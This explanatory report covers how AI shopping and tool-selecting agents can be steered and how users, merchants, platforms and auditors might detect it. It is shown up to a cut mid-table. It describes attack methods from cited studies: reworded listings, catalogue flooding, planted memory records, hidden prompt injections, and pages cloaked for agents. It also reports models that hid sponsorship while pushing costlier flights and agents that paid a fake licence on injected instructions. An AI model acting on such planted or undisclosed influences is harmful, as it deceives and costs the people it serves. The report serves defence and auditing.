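# Why steered choices by AI agents are hard to detect, and what evidence can reveal them

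## How an AI agent makes a choice and where it can be steered

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by calling outside tools, such as a search engine, a shop's catalogue or a payment service. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) cites estimates that 30 to 45 percent of US consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products, and that roughly 23 percent made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. Agents also make choices that shoppers don't see, such as which weather service to query, which source to read or which software to run. Whoever offers an option gains when the agent picks it, so sellers, platforms and the companies that run agents all have a reason to steer the choice. A steered choice is hard to recognise afterwards because it looks like any other.

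### One purchase, stage by stage

An office manager asks her firm's purchasing agent for a label printer under $150 that meets the firm's specification. The agent turns her request into a search, which returns five printers, from sellers A to E. These form the candidate set, the options the agent chooses from. Software then copies each printer's listing into the model's context, the text the model works from at that moment. A listing is the text and data that describe an option, and the seller usually writes it. The context also holds the manager's request, the standing instructions of the operator (the company that runs the agent) and any notes the agent has kept from earlier jobs. The model picks seller C's printer at $139, although seller A's printer meets the same specification and costs $119. It writes a short rationale, the reasons for its choice, saying that the printer fits the specification,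 costs less than the limit and is a best-seller. Then it places the order.

The point at which the model picks one option is the selection step. Much of the outcome hangs on what comes before it, because a large catalogue will not fit into a model's context. Jawad and Brunel (2026), in *ToolFlood*, describe the common arrangement for agents that pick software tools. A retrieval program converts the request and the text of every catalogue entry into lists of numbers, scores each entry by how close its numbers lie to those of the request, and hands the model only the *k* closest entries, where *k* is a small number such as five. The model's choice is then a draw from a probability distribution:

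P(option | request, candidate set)

An entry that retrieval leaves out has zero probability of being chosen, however good it is. *MemMorph* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds the agent's stored memories to the conditions that this probability depends on. The operator's instructions also belong among those conditions. Training determines the probability function P itself.

### What makes a choice a steered one

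A steered choice is one that would probably have been different without an influence that the user did not authorize. The order for C's printer can't show whether the choice was steered, because it doesn't record what the agent would have bought without such an influence.

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' purchases in two versions of nine simulated marketplaces. Both versions have the same request, catalogue, prices and product facts, but one adds eight common selling devices, including sponsored placement, urgency messages and fees that appear late. These devices favour a random set of products that excludes the best one for the user. Agents from five model families bought the best product in 78.6% of runs in the plain version and 17.3% with the devices on. Since only the presentation differs, the 61.3-point gap measures its effect. Longer reasoning helped considerably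 in the general-retail shop with the devices on, where GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 51.7% of runs at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort. But when the catalogue grew to 2,112 products, the same model at high effort bought the best product in 90.0% of runs in the plain version and in none of 50 with the devices on. All eight devices ran together in these tests, so the results are from a stress test and don't estimate what happens in ordinary shops.

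An agent can also buy the wrong product without being steered. In the plain version of those marketplaces, agents missed the best product in more than a fifth of runs. Li and colleagues also identified 23 runs in which the agent found the best product but then dropped it because it misread, forgot or misjudged a fact, most often by mistaking the list price for the price it would actually pay. The same kind of mistake becomes steering when someone arranges for it to happen. When the researchers made search results show only a product's base price and put the price of the required configuration on a later page, one model made 35 poor purchases in 60 runs, all of that product. The model may make the same mistake in both cases, so finding that it got the price wrong doesn't show whether it was steered.

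Chance is another innocent explanation. Models draw their output partly at random, so an agent given the same five listings might buy C's printer today and A's tomorrow. An agent with no preference among the five would still buy C's about one time in five. Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) note in *ToolTweak* that chance variation affects selection even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness.

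Some information should change an agent's choice. Suppose C's listing mentions a three-year warranty and A's offers none. If C's listing left out the warranty, the agent might well switch to A, so the listing did influence the choice. But the manager would want her agent to weigh a warranty, and the definition includes the words "did not authorize" to exclude this kind of influence.

They do not settle every case. Suppose C's listing truthfully says "best-seller", and the agent would have bought A's printer without those words. A cue is any text, label or placement that changes how likely the agent is to choose an option. Li and colleagues count popularity cues and badges as steering devices, even though none of their devices falsifies a fact that matters to the decision. They point out that regulators restrict some related practices, such as revealing fees late, because true statements can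 still leave a false impression. But a buyer who cannot test five printers may reasonably take high sales as a sign that a printer works, as many human purchasing managers do.

Whether the extra $20 is a loss depends on what the manager asked for. If she had asked for the cheapest printer that met the specification, sales figures would be irrelevant and the extra $20 would be a loss. But she asked for one under $150, which leaves open how much a saving below that limit is worth to her. The best-seller claim then works as a tiebreaker that she neither requested nor ruled out. One sensible test is whether she would accept that reason if she saw it next to A's price. Reasonable people will give different answers, so an investigator should say which standard they applied.

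### Five places where influence enters

An AI agent's choice can be steered through anything it depends on: the text of the listings, which candidates appear and in what order, the agent's memory, the operator's instructions, and preferences the model acquired in training.

Of these, the listing is the easiest for a seller to influence, because the seller writes it. An agent choosing among software tools has little information beyond each tool's name, description and input format. Sneh and colleagues tested groups of five real tools that could do the same job, so the average selection rate (the share of trials in which the agent picks a given tool) was about 20%. They then reworded one tool's name and description, mostly to sound more like sales language, without changing the tool itself. Averaged over tasks and tools, the reworded tool's selection rate rose to 81.6% on DeepSeek's model and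 to 34.0% on Llama 3.1, with four other models in between. All six models are small or old by current standards.

In the definition of a steered choice, "probably" means more likely than not, and only one of these two results is enough to meet that standard. On DeepSeek's model, the reworded tool won about 82 requests in 100. At most 20 of those would have gone to it anyway, so at least three quarters of its wins came from the wording, and any one of them was probably steered. On Llama 3.1, it won 34 in 100, of which 20 might have gone to it anyway. The rewording clearly raised the total, but we cannot tell from these averages whether any particular pick was probably a result of it.

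A seller who controls what the agent sees has less need to persuade it. Jawad and Brunel added an average of 145 entries to a catalogue of 11,759 tools, an increase of about 1.2%, and for 91% of test requests, none of the five tools that reached the model was genuine. However carefully the model chose, it could then only pick a tool from the party that had added the entries. The test requests came from ten tasks for which the added entries had been prepared. The result applies to open catalogues, where anyone can publish, and Jawad and Brunel do not extend their claim to vetted company catalogues. In the printer case, the agent would see five listings from five shopfronts with a single owner, and none from seller A.

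The order of the candidate set matters as well as its contents. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) documents a preference for early options among shopping agents. Some of the set's contents are ordinary advertising. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed public servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The survey found evidence of advertising on 579 of 101,363 open server addresses, or 0.57%. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads collected carried an explicit sponsored label. Advertising of this kind is rare so far, but the count is a lower bound because the researchers could not examine another 159,724 addresses that required credentials.

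Many agents keep a long-term memory, a store of notes from past jobs that they consult before new ones. Zhang and colleagues planted three records in a store that held 300 genuine ones. The agent then had to choose between two legitimate tools, one cautious and one hazardous. It chose the hazardous one in 50.5% to 85.9% of tasks, depending on the model and the test set. The planted records read like ordinary experience: a technical fact, an incident report and a house policy. Their effect weakened slowly as the store grew, and with 2,000 genuine records the agent still chose the hazardous tool in 43.1% of tasks. The result is limited to attackers who know how the memory software works and to tasks that consist of a single choice. In the printer example, the planted record could be a note from some months ago that seller C's units come back for repair less often. Every listing on the day of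 the purchase could be honest and complete, so inspecting the listings would not reveal the steering.

Steering can also come from the operator, the company that runs the agent. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant, with standing instructions that suggested but did not require favouring certain airlines. When the choice was between a sponsored flight and an unsponsored one at little more than half the price, 18 of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Among the leading models, the rate ranged from 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight more often to customers whose messages suggested they were well off (64.1%) than to those whose messages suggested they had little money (48.6%). The models also often failed to disclose the sponsorship.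 An operator is entitled to instruct its own agent, but this still counts as steering under the definition used here because the traveller never agreed to it.

A model can also have preferences before any of this begins. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) offered seven models sets of tools that did the same job and found that the models either fixed on a single provider or favoured whichever tools came earlier in the context. Repeated exposure to one provider during pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, strengthened the preference for that provider. Perhaps nobody intended these preferences. The definition of a steered choice does not require intent, only an unauthorized influence that probably made the difference, but most people would judge a habit picked up from web text very differently from a planted record. A trained preference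 is also the hardest of the five to test. An investigator can delete a sentence from a listing and run the choice again, but removing one preference from a finished model without changing the rest is a research problem.

### Why steering is quiet

Most security checks look for a forbidden event, such as customer records leaving the network or a payment going to an unapproved account. Attacks on agents can cause such events. Sneh and colleagues cite earlier work in which a tool's description led agents to read secrets and pass private data to an outsider. A rule can describe this kind of event in advance, and software can block it or at least log it.

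The order for C's printer breaks no rule, because the manager gave the agent permission to buy a label printer for less than $150. The agent's rationale is plausible and may be entirely true. But the manager sees only a confirmation for C's printer and a sentence or two of reasons, with nothing about the other four printers. To learn that A's printer cost $119, she would have to repeat the search she had delegated to the agent.

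In all 50 large-catalogue runs in *CAVEAT*, the agent looked only at the first of 88 pages of results and bought a product that met the user's stated requirements. An auditor who only compared each order with those requirements would have passed every one and missed how little of the catalogue the agent had searched.

The small sums make a complaint even less likely. The firm loses at most $20 on this order, too little for most firms to investigate, and like every other buyer it has a working printer and a receipt. Seller C gains a sale that it might not have made, and steering becomes profitable when this happens repeatedly. Sneh and colleagues note that steering has to work across many different requests, whereas a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safety rules, succeeds once the model's defences fail. A seller who wins an extra 14 purchases in every 100 earns a good return.

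## What users, merchants, platforms and auditors can see

An investigation usually begins when somebody finds an outcome odd. The office manager, seller A, the marketplace that hosts the five listings, and an auditor whom the firm calls in later could each have noticed something about the order for C's printer. Each sees part of what happened and can explain that part without assuming that the choice was steered.

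| Party | What it sees | What it cannot see | Innocent explanation that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The product, its price and a short rationale | The options the agent passed over, their listings, the operator's instructions | The product suits the request, and the agent chose it on merit |
| Merchant | Its own sales, prices and listing | What buyers asked for, and whether the agent ever considered its product | Chance, a model update, a rival's price cut or a change in ranking |
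| Platform | Listings, rankings and orders for every seller, plus the conversations if it runs the agent | What the buyer would have bought without the influence; with an outside agent, also the request and the agent's context | The agent matches buyers with products better than the old search page did |
| Auditor | Past orders and rationales, and answers to its own test requests | The listings, memory and instructions that were in the model's context at the time | Users wanted different things, or prices and stock had changed |

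### Users

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Francesco Salvi and two colleagues at Princeton University tested how often people notice that a shopping assistant is steering them. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a conversation with one of five leading models of early 2026. The software secretly and randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, so if the promotion had no effect, people would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

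The researchers divided the participants into five groups of about 400. The search group saw sponsored books at the top of each page of results. One chat group saw the sponsored book first in a row of recommendations, with a neutral description. In the other three groups, the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these groups got no disclosure, another got a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels throughout, and in the third the model was also told to hide its attempts at persuasion.

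| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Accuracy among those who reported bias | Accuracy for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
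| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias, and those who had then named the products they thought the system favoured. Each person's accuracy score was the share of the named products that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. The whole group's accuracy is therefore roughly the share who noticed bias multiplied by the accuracy of those people. For open persuasion, this is 22.3% × 80.1%, or 17.9%. The group's accuracy was low because most people noticed no bias, even though those who did usually named the right book.

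In the search group, people picked sponsored books at a rate that chance alone could explain, so many of those who reported no bias may have been right about their own purchase. The low scores are stronger evidence that people missed an influence in the persuasion groups, where the models changed a large share of the choices.

In the group with hidden persuasion, 14.6% of people reported bias, which was not statistically distinguishable from the share in either of the groups without persuasion. Someone who only counted complaints would therefore have found nothing unusual, although sponsored books were selling at twice the rate expected from chance. But when a follow-up question asked about the product, the people in this group who suspected bias were right 68% of the time, against 24% on the search page. The 68% is a rough figure because it comes from only 59 people. An investigator who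 has received complaints should ask each customer which product the agent seemed to favour, and check whether the answers agree.

Even someone who knew the experiment's full results could not tell whether a particular choice was steered. With hidden persuasion, about 41 people in 100 chose a sponsored book, and up to 20 might have done so anyway, so each of those choices was only slightly more likely than not to have been steered. With open persuasion, the odds that a sponsored choice had been steered were at least two to one.

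The share of sponsored picks was 5.7 points lower with the warning and "Sponsored" tags, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than half of the people who received an explicit warning reported any bias. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants noticed the label but didn't consider it when judging the model's arguments. Some may also have thought that an openly labelled promotion isn't a bias.

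Customer satisfaction is no better as a warning sign. On a five-point scale, people rated the overall experience at 3.85 with search and between 4.03 and 4.16 in the four chat groups. The chat that merely placed sponsored books first and the chat that openly pushed them both scored 4.16, so people seem to have liked the conversation whether or not the chat pushed sponsored books. The paper's main text reports that satisfaction with the session was significantly higher than with search in all four chat groups, but the supplementary tables show a significant improvement in only two. Confidence that the book was a good fit hardly differed between the groups.

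The researchers also checked whether people stood by their choices. Each participant could keep the book or take a dollar instead, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. The researchers then explained the experiment's purpose, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups and by 1.2 points in the search group, where the change could be chance. These percentages include the many people who had already taken the dollar. Of the roughly 152 people in the open persuasion group who had first kept their book, 26 (about one in six) gave it up after the disclosure, and the rest still kept it.

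One reason for their loyalty is that the sponsored books suited readers, on average, as well as the others did, because the software picked them at random from the titles that best matched each search. The experiment shows that steering can go unnoticed when the buyer loses little by it. It didn't test how many people would notice if the assistant pushed a worse product or an expensive one. The researchers had also asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere, which a suspicious shopper could do.

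The models' text contained evidence of the steering. When the models persuaded openly, their descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than those of other books, which got more caveats and flatter summaries. Conversations with more of this hedging about the alternatives were more likely to end in a sponsored pick, but the researchers did not vary the hedging, so they can't be sure it was the cause. When the models were told to hide their intent, the gap in length shrank to 29 words. A shopper could in principle spot such a gap, but few will check the length of descriptions of books they have already rejected.

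All these people read about several books and made the final choice themselves, while the office manager did neither. We can reasonably infer that people who delegate the whole purchase will detect steering less often, because they see fewer of the signs, but the experiment did not test this. The inference could fail if people inspect a parcel they didn't choose more closely than a book they did. The 61.2% figure is even less applicable to delegated purchases, because it measures how easily a model persuades a person, not what happens when the model makes the choice.

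### Merchants

Seller A never learns that the manager's agent looked at its printer and bought a different one. It sees only its sales totals, which vary from week to week for no particular reason.

Suppose that agents buy 200 label printers a week in this marketplace and that A usually makes 20% of the sales. A then expects 40 sales a week. If each purchase is independent of the others, the standard deviation, which measures the usual spread around that number, is

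√(200 × 0.20 × 0.80) ≈ 5.7

In about two weeks out of three, then, A's sales will be between 34 and 46. Suppose steering cuts A's share from 20% to 16%. A loses a fifth of its business with agents, and its expected weekly sales drop from 40 to 32. That drop is only 1.4 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce sales that low or lower about one week in eleven. Among a hundred sellers in A's position, about nine would see such a drop in a week without steering.

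Waiting longer helps A distinguish a real drop from chance, up to a point. Over four weeks, A expects 160 sales and makes 128. The shortfall is now 2.8 standard deviations, which would occur by chance only a few times in a thousand. That calculation assumes A knows its normal share is exactly 20%. If A has to estimate that share from the four weeks before the drop, those weeks also contain chance variation, and the same fall is only about 2.1 standard deviations.

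The real spread may also be wider than the formula's 5.7, because purchases aren't independent when thousands of buyers use the same model and it reads the same listings, so sales can rise and fall together. Many sellers also know their own sales but not the market's. If A doesn't know the total number of purchases, it can't tell a smaller share from a slow month, because 32 sales could be 16% of 200 purchases or 20% of 160.

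By the time A has ruled out chance, other things will have changed too. A rival may have cut its price. The marketplace may have reordered its search results, which strongly affects agents that favour the options they read first. The operator may have moved to a new model, and models differed widely under the same instructions in the flight-booking tests by Wu and colleagues.

A little-known seller with a popular product could lose sales when customers move from search pages to chatbots, even if nobody has paid for or planned the change in what customers see. Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Some used ordinary search, some used ChatGPT or Gemini, and some used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive products. Amazon's own search tends to give prominence to products that sell in large numbers,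 whereas the chatbots drew attention to established brands.

If the marketplace marks which orders come from agents, seller A can narrow down the causes of a drop in sales by comparing groups of buyers over the same weeks. A rival's price cut should reduce A's sales both to agents and to people who shop for themselves. If only sales to agents fell, the cause probably lies with the agents. If the drop is limited to agents that run on one model, an update to that model is a likely cause. Steering aimed at that model would produce the same pattern, so A would still need to know what the agents had read.

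### Platforms

Unlike seller A, the marketplace knows how many printers each seller sold, at what prices, and how it ranked them that day. If it also runs the agent, it has the conversations and standing instructions, and may be the only party that could investigate the order without asking others for data.

A platform's ordinary business figures won't give it a reason to check for steering. Suppose that revenue rises 8% after a marketplace introduces a shopping agent. The agent may be finding products that people want and would never have found on page six of the search results, or it may be selling them more expensive ones. In Zac and Gal's experiment, people who used a chatbot spent more than people who used search, by over a euro on average when the chatbot had instructions to steer them. The products they chose were no better, judging by their Amazon ratings. A retailer who looked only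 at revenue would have counted this as a success.

Customer surveys could mislead in either direction. Zac and Gal's participants trusted the chatbots less than search and found the task harder, but still spent more, while the e-book readers enjoyed the chat more. Neither group was good at noticing the steering. Returns are a more promising measure because customers may send back the wrong product, but the office manager has no reason to return a printer that works.

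Many platforms will not run the agents that shop on them. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet agent shops for its users. In the summer of 2026, a US appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against the agent. The court held, on the record before it, that the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems under the federal computer-fraud statute. A marketplace can see the pages such an agent requests and the order it places, but not what the user asked for, what the agent read on other sites or who pays the agent's operator.

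### Auditors

An auditor can collect more outputs than anyone else, including thousands of past orders and as many test purchases as the budget allows. But to decide whether a seller's claim, a planted memory or an operator's instruction led the model to choose C's printer, the auditor also needs to know what was in the model's context when it chose. Salvi and colleagues observe that auditing these systems is hard without access to their objectives, constraints and logs. The operator can hand over the model's inputs only if it logged them at the time.

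Transcripts help reveal steering when the user and the AI have had a conversation. Zac and Gal found that a neutral language model could identify manipulative framing in chatbot recommendations with moderate accuracy. It would have much less text to assess in the printer case, where the agent wrote a sentence or two and placed an order.

Even with full transcripts, an auditor would struggle to tell whether sponsorship explains an agent's behavior. If an agent describes one publisher's books at greater length than everyone else's, the publisher may be paying for that, or its books may suit the people who asked. The Princeton researchers could rule out the second explanation because they had chosen the sponsored books at random. An auditor working from existing transcripts has no such random assignment, and must either create one with controlled tests or obtain the agent's inputs and run the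 choice again.

### What EU law requires companies to disclose about ranking

The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation (P2B) protects businesses that depend on online intermediaries and search engines. Article 5 requires intermediaries, such as marketplaces, to state in their terms the main parameters that determine ranking and why those parameters matter more than others. Search engines must publish a similar description. Both must explain how payment can affect ranking if they allow it to, but neither has to reveal its algorithm.

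The P2B Regulation began to apply on 12 July 2020, according to the legal publisher LexisNexis, but regulators largely neglected it for years. BDK Advokati's *P2B Regulation has teeth* describes two recent exceptions. An Italian order in November 2025 required the marketplace Refurbed to change its terms, and Booking changed its terms by a French regulator's deadline in January 2026.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the P2B Regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position in October 2026 and would repeal only parts of the regulation, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Parliament had not yet adopted a position at that point, as The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on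 AI data use* reported, so the ranking duties still applied. Repeal would also affect the Digital Markets Act, which takes its definition of a search engine from the P2B Regulation (Göhsl, 2026, *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*).

P2B fits a marketplace better than an independent shopping agent. Under its definition, an intermediary must have contracts with the businesses that sell through it, and an agent that visits shops on a user's behalf may have none. Such an agent could still count as a search engine if it lets people search, in principle, all websites. The regulation also concerns sales to consumers, so it would not cover an agent that only buys for companies. Seller A could learn from the marketplace's published parameters how the marketplace ranks printers in general, but not how the manager's agent chose among five of them.

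The Digital Services Act (DSA), also in force, requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms (Article 27). An agent that hosts no listings is not clearly an online platform under the Act. But the Act also regulates search engines, and on 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large one, the first AI chatbot to receive that status. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, so smaller agents are exempt from the extra duties.

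Those duties begin in January 2027. They include risk assessments, independent audits and a public repository of advertisements, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). Approved researchers will be able to request data to study systemic risks, meaning society-wide harms. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation, already uses this right to study whether Google's AI summaries divert readers from news sites. A study of how ChatGPT selects its sources across millions of answers might well qualify, but one firm's complaint about a printer almost certainly would not. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, and Vermeulen and Lemoine consider it unsettled how far the duties extend to conversations without a search.

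The Commission's draft Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November 2026, would apply both to a retailer's own shopping assistant and to an independent agent that buys from many shops. On first use, consumers would choose whether the agent needs their approval for every purchase, some purchases or none. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a purchase, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's approval. William Fry calls this the sharpest clause in the article on agents, since it applies even to consumers who have waived approval for everything else. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the Act entered into force.

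The labelled group in the e-book experiment gives some reason to doubt that disclosure alone will change many choices, although its participants did not have to approve a purchase that an agent had already prepared. The clause also covers only the provider's own payments and conflicts of interest, so it would not require disclosure when a seller pays the provider nothing but rewrites a listing so that agents prefer it. The Act would not help the office manager either, because it protects consumers and she was buying for her firm.

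## Inspecting what the agent read

A seller that rewrites its listing to attract agents has no payment to disclose, but an inspector can read the new text, along with the other listings, web pages and saved notes that the agent used. Instructions addressed to the model are the easiest steering to find because they look out of place in a product description. Pages that a website sends only to agents are harder to find. Ordinary sales language is the hardest to judge because honest sellers use it too.

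### Planted instructions

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that someone puts in a web page, listing or document, hoping a model will read it and obey. This can work because the user's request and the seller's text reach the model in one context, with no reliable boundary between them.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two catalogues of internet servers for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions, and confirmed 15,387 such instructions. About 70% were in places that browsers don't display, such as comments in the code, data meant for search engines, and the headers that a server sends before the page. Styling hid more than half of the rest, for example by making the text the same colour as the background. When the researchers loaded the pages in a browser, they could see only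 236 of the instructions. An inspector should therefore read the server's full response as well as the page on the screen.

Only about one in ten of these instructions promoted a product, a website or a person. Many of the others were meant to disrupt programs that copy web content, or to reveal which visitors were bots. An instruction to return random numbers would not explain why the agent bought seller C's printer, so the inspector has to consider what the agent was instructed to do.

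Models also ignore most of these instructions. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise 100 pages, each in four forms. The models obeyed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs when given the page as plain text, 1.1% when given its code, and 0.2% when given the server's full response. Plain text is the riskiest form because it no longer shows that the instruction was hidden, so it looks like any other sentence. The 0.2% figure is partly an artefact, since about a quarter of the full responses caused errors, mostly because they were too long for the model. The study tested summaries rather than purchases, but it shows that the inspector needs to know which form of the page reached the model.

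Planted instructions can also target an agent's memory. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that its researchers had spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic and found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The links sat behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI" and opened the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt requested a summary, but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor.

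If someone at the office manager's firm pressed such a button on seller C's blog weeks before the purchase, the printer listings would show no trace. Microsoft recommends reading the assistant's saved memories, and searching email, chat and browsing logs for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". A matching link shows that somebody tried to plant a memory, but not that the assistant stored it. The success of such attempts varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in its own Copilot. Searching links for these words would also miss records like those in the *MemMorph* experiments, which are worded like an ordinary incident report or house policy.

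*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, describes two live campaigns and a test of 26 models against them. One campaign used a fake software documentation site, where text hidden from human readers claimed that a developer had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. For the test, Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments in a closed environment, and gave it no spending limit. Four of the 26 models paid: two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini.

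The other campaign is closer to a steered choice between sources. A fake site posed as DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and hidden text presented it as the authoritative address. No model accepted the fake when Zscaler also supplied the official site. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it appeared alone. Zscaler reports one verdict per model, so the test shows which models the fake can fool but not how often. The results suggest that an inspector who finds a planted instruction should also check what else the agent read, because a genuine source may have been enough to stop the instruction from working.

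Most known cases in the field left readable text, so they are weak evidence of how common quieter steering is. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their search phrases may miss indirect, disguised or non-English instructions. Google ran a similar search and warns that it may miss uncommon wording. It found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025, but that category covers theft and destruction, not promotion, which Google counts separately. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor the security firm Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. That is only mildly reassuring, because anyone running a careful campaign would avoid well-known phrases.

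### Pages that only agents receive

An inspector who opens a page in an ordinary browser may not see what the agent saw, because websites can recognise agents and send them something different. Dishonest sites have long used this practice, called cloaking, to fool search engines. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, recorded how people and seven browsing agents booked flights, shopped and took part in a forum on a test website. The agents typed, scrolled and moved the mouse differently from people and from one another. The researchers' detector recognised all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detection recognised one.

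Websites can therefore tell when an agent is visiting, but no one knows how many exploit this. In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) lists a large-scale search for such pages as future work. The archive that Khodayari and colleagues searched would not contain them, because its crawler doesn't present itself as a shopping agent.

*OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), by the security company SPLX, shows how much an agent's choice can depend on which copy of a page it receives. SPLX invented a job and five candidates, each with a résumé on a separate web page. People and agents saw the same page for four of the candidates. For the fifth, agents received a résumé with inflated job titles and achievements. Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, gave the fifth candidate 88 points out of 100 and ranked her first. When SPLX gave the same model the résumés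 that people see, she scored 26 and came last.

The altered résumé contained no instructions, so a search for planted instructions would have found nothing even in the agent's copy. The test was small, and it also changed how the model read the résumés, from the web the first time and from downloaded files the second. But the other four candidates received the same scores both times, which suggests that reading from files made no difference.

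Seller C could do something similar on its own website. This would be harder on the marketplace, which controls the pages visitors receive. If agents got a different version of C's listing there, the inspector would have to ask the marketplace why.

Pages also change over time. Khodayari and colleagues found their examples in an archive from October 2025 and revisited the pages in January 2026. By then, about a third of the instructions in page bodies were gone. Some sites had removed a listing or changed a form. Others might have sent the researchers' automated browser a different version, so the team rechecked these pages by hand in an ordinary browser.

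The inspector therefore needs the copy that the agent received, in the form that reached the model. If nobody kept it, the inspector can request the page once as an ordinary visitor and once as an agent, and compare the results. Zychlinski proposes that security services run crawlers that imitate agents to make this comparison. A difference in price, specification or claims needs an explanation, while a difference in layout may only mean that the site sends a lighter page to machines. Two identical copies are only weak evidence that the site did not steer the agent, because the site may have changed since the purchase, or it may recognise the firm's real agent but not the imitation.

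### Sales language

Suppose the inspector has the right copies of all five printer listings and finds no instructions in them, but Seller C's listing calls its printer world-class and a favourite in offices everywhere. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested whether such praise changes which software tool an agent picks.

In each trial, a model received one request and two listings, and had to call one of the tools. Both listings contained the same description of what the tool does. One might also contain praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", or a checkable specification, such as the resolution of the forecast. Neutral filler kept the listings about equal in length. There were four kinds of praise (superlatives, popularity, endorsements and promises of good results), and "stacked" praise combined all four. A script confirmed that the praise contained no numbers, units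 or words about what the tool could do. Each trial also ran with the listings in the opposite order.

Wang ran two preregistered studies, with hypotheses and analysis fixed before data collection, on two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Stacked praise raised a tool's selection rate from 53% to 96% on nano and from 47% to 90% on mini, or about 43 points on each. A checkable specification raised it by 28 points on nano and 40 on mini, about as much as a single superlative that no one could verify. These figures don't show how much praise is worth in money, because measuring that requires tests that also vary the price.

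Even an effect this large doesn't show whether a particular pick was steered. Without praise, nano chose the other tool in 47 of 100 trials, so praise can account for at most 47 of its 96 picks, just under half. An inspector who knows the listing's position can judge better. When the praised tool came second, nano chose it 29% of the time without praise and 98% with it, so praise caused at least 69 of every 98 picks. When it came first, the rate rose only from 76% to 94%, so praise explains at most about a quarter of the picks. Whether praise probably caused a pick therefore depends on the order in which the tools were listed.

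Wang also tested choices where the praised tool couldn't do the job. If it covered the wrong region or language, neither model ever picked it. But if its numerical limit was too low for the task, stacked praise raised how often nano picked it from 16% to 51%, and how often mini did from 0% to 21%. In one task, the user wanted to send a newsletter to 120 subscribers. The praised tool could reach 3 recipients and the other tool 500. Nano never chose the smaller tool without praise, but chose it in 20% of trials with praise. Nano did worst with a 300 MB file, when the options were a tool limited to 5 MB and one limited to 2 GB. It chose the 5 MB tool in 50% of trials without praise and 80% with praise. Converting between units may be part of the difficulty, but Wang tested too few applications to be sure.

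Mistakes of this kind are useful to an inspector because nobody can defend choosing a 3-recipient tool as a matter of taste. On nano's overall figures, adding the praise caused at least 35 of every 51 wrong picks. Some of that effect may be due to length, since the praise made the listings longer in these trials. Wang also separated numeric limits from the others only after seeing the data. For a label printer, the critical number might be the maximum label width. The inspector should check each figure in C's listing, including its units, against the manager's specification.

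The second preregistered study tested a remedy, putting each tool's limits in labelled fields instead of prose. The table shows how often nano chose the tool that could do the job when the limit was numeric. The number for prose without praise comes from the first study, which used the same listings.

| Format of the listings | No praise | Praise on the weaker tool |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 84% | 49% |
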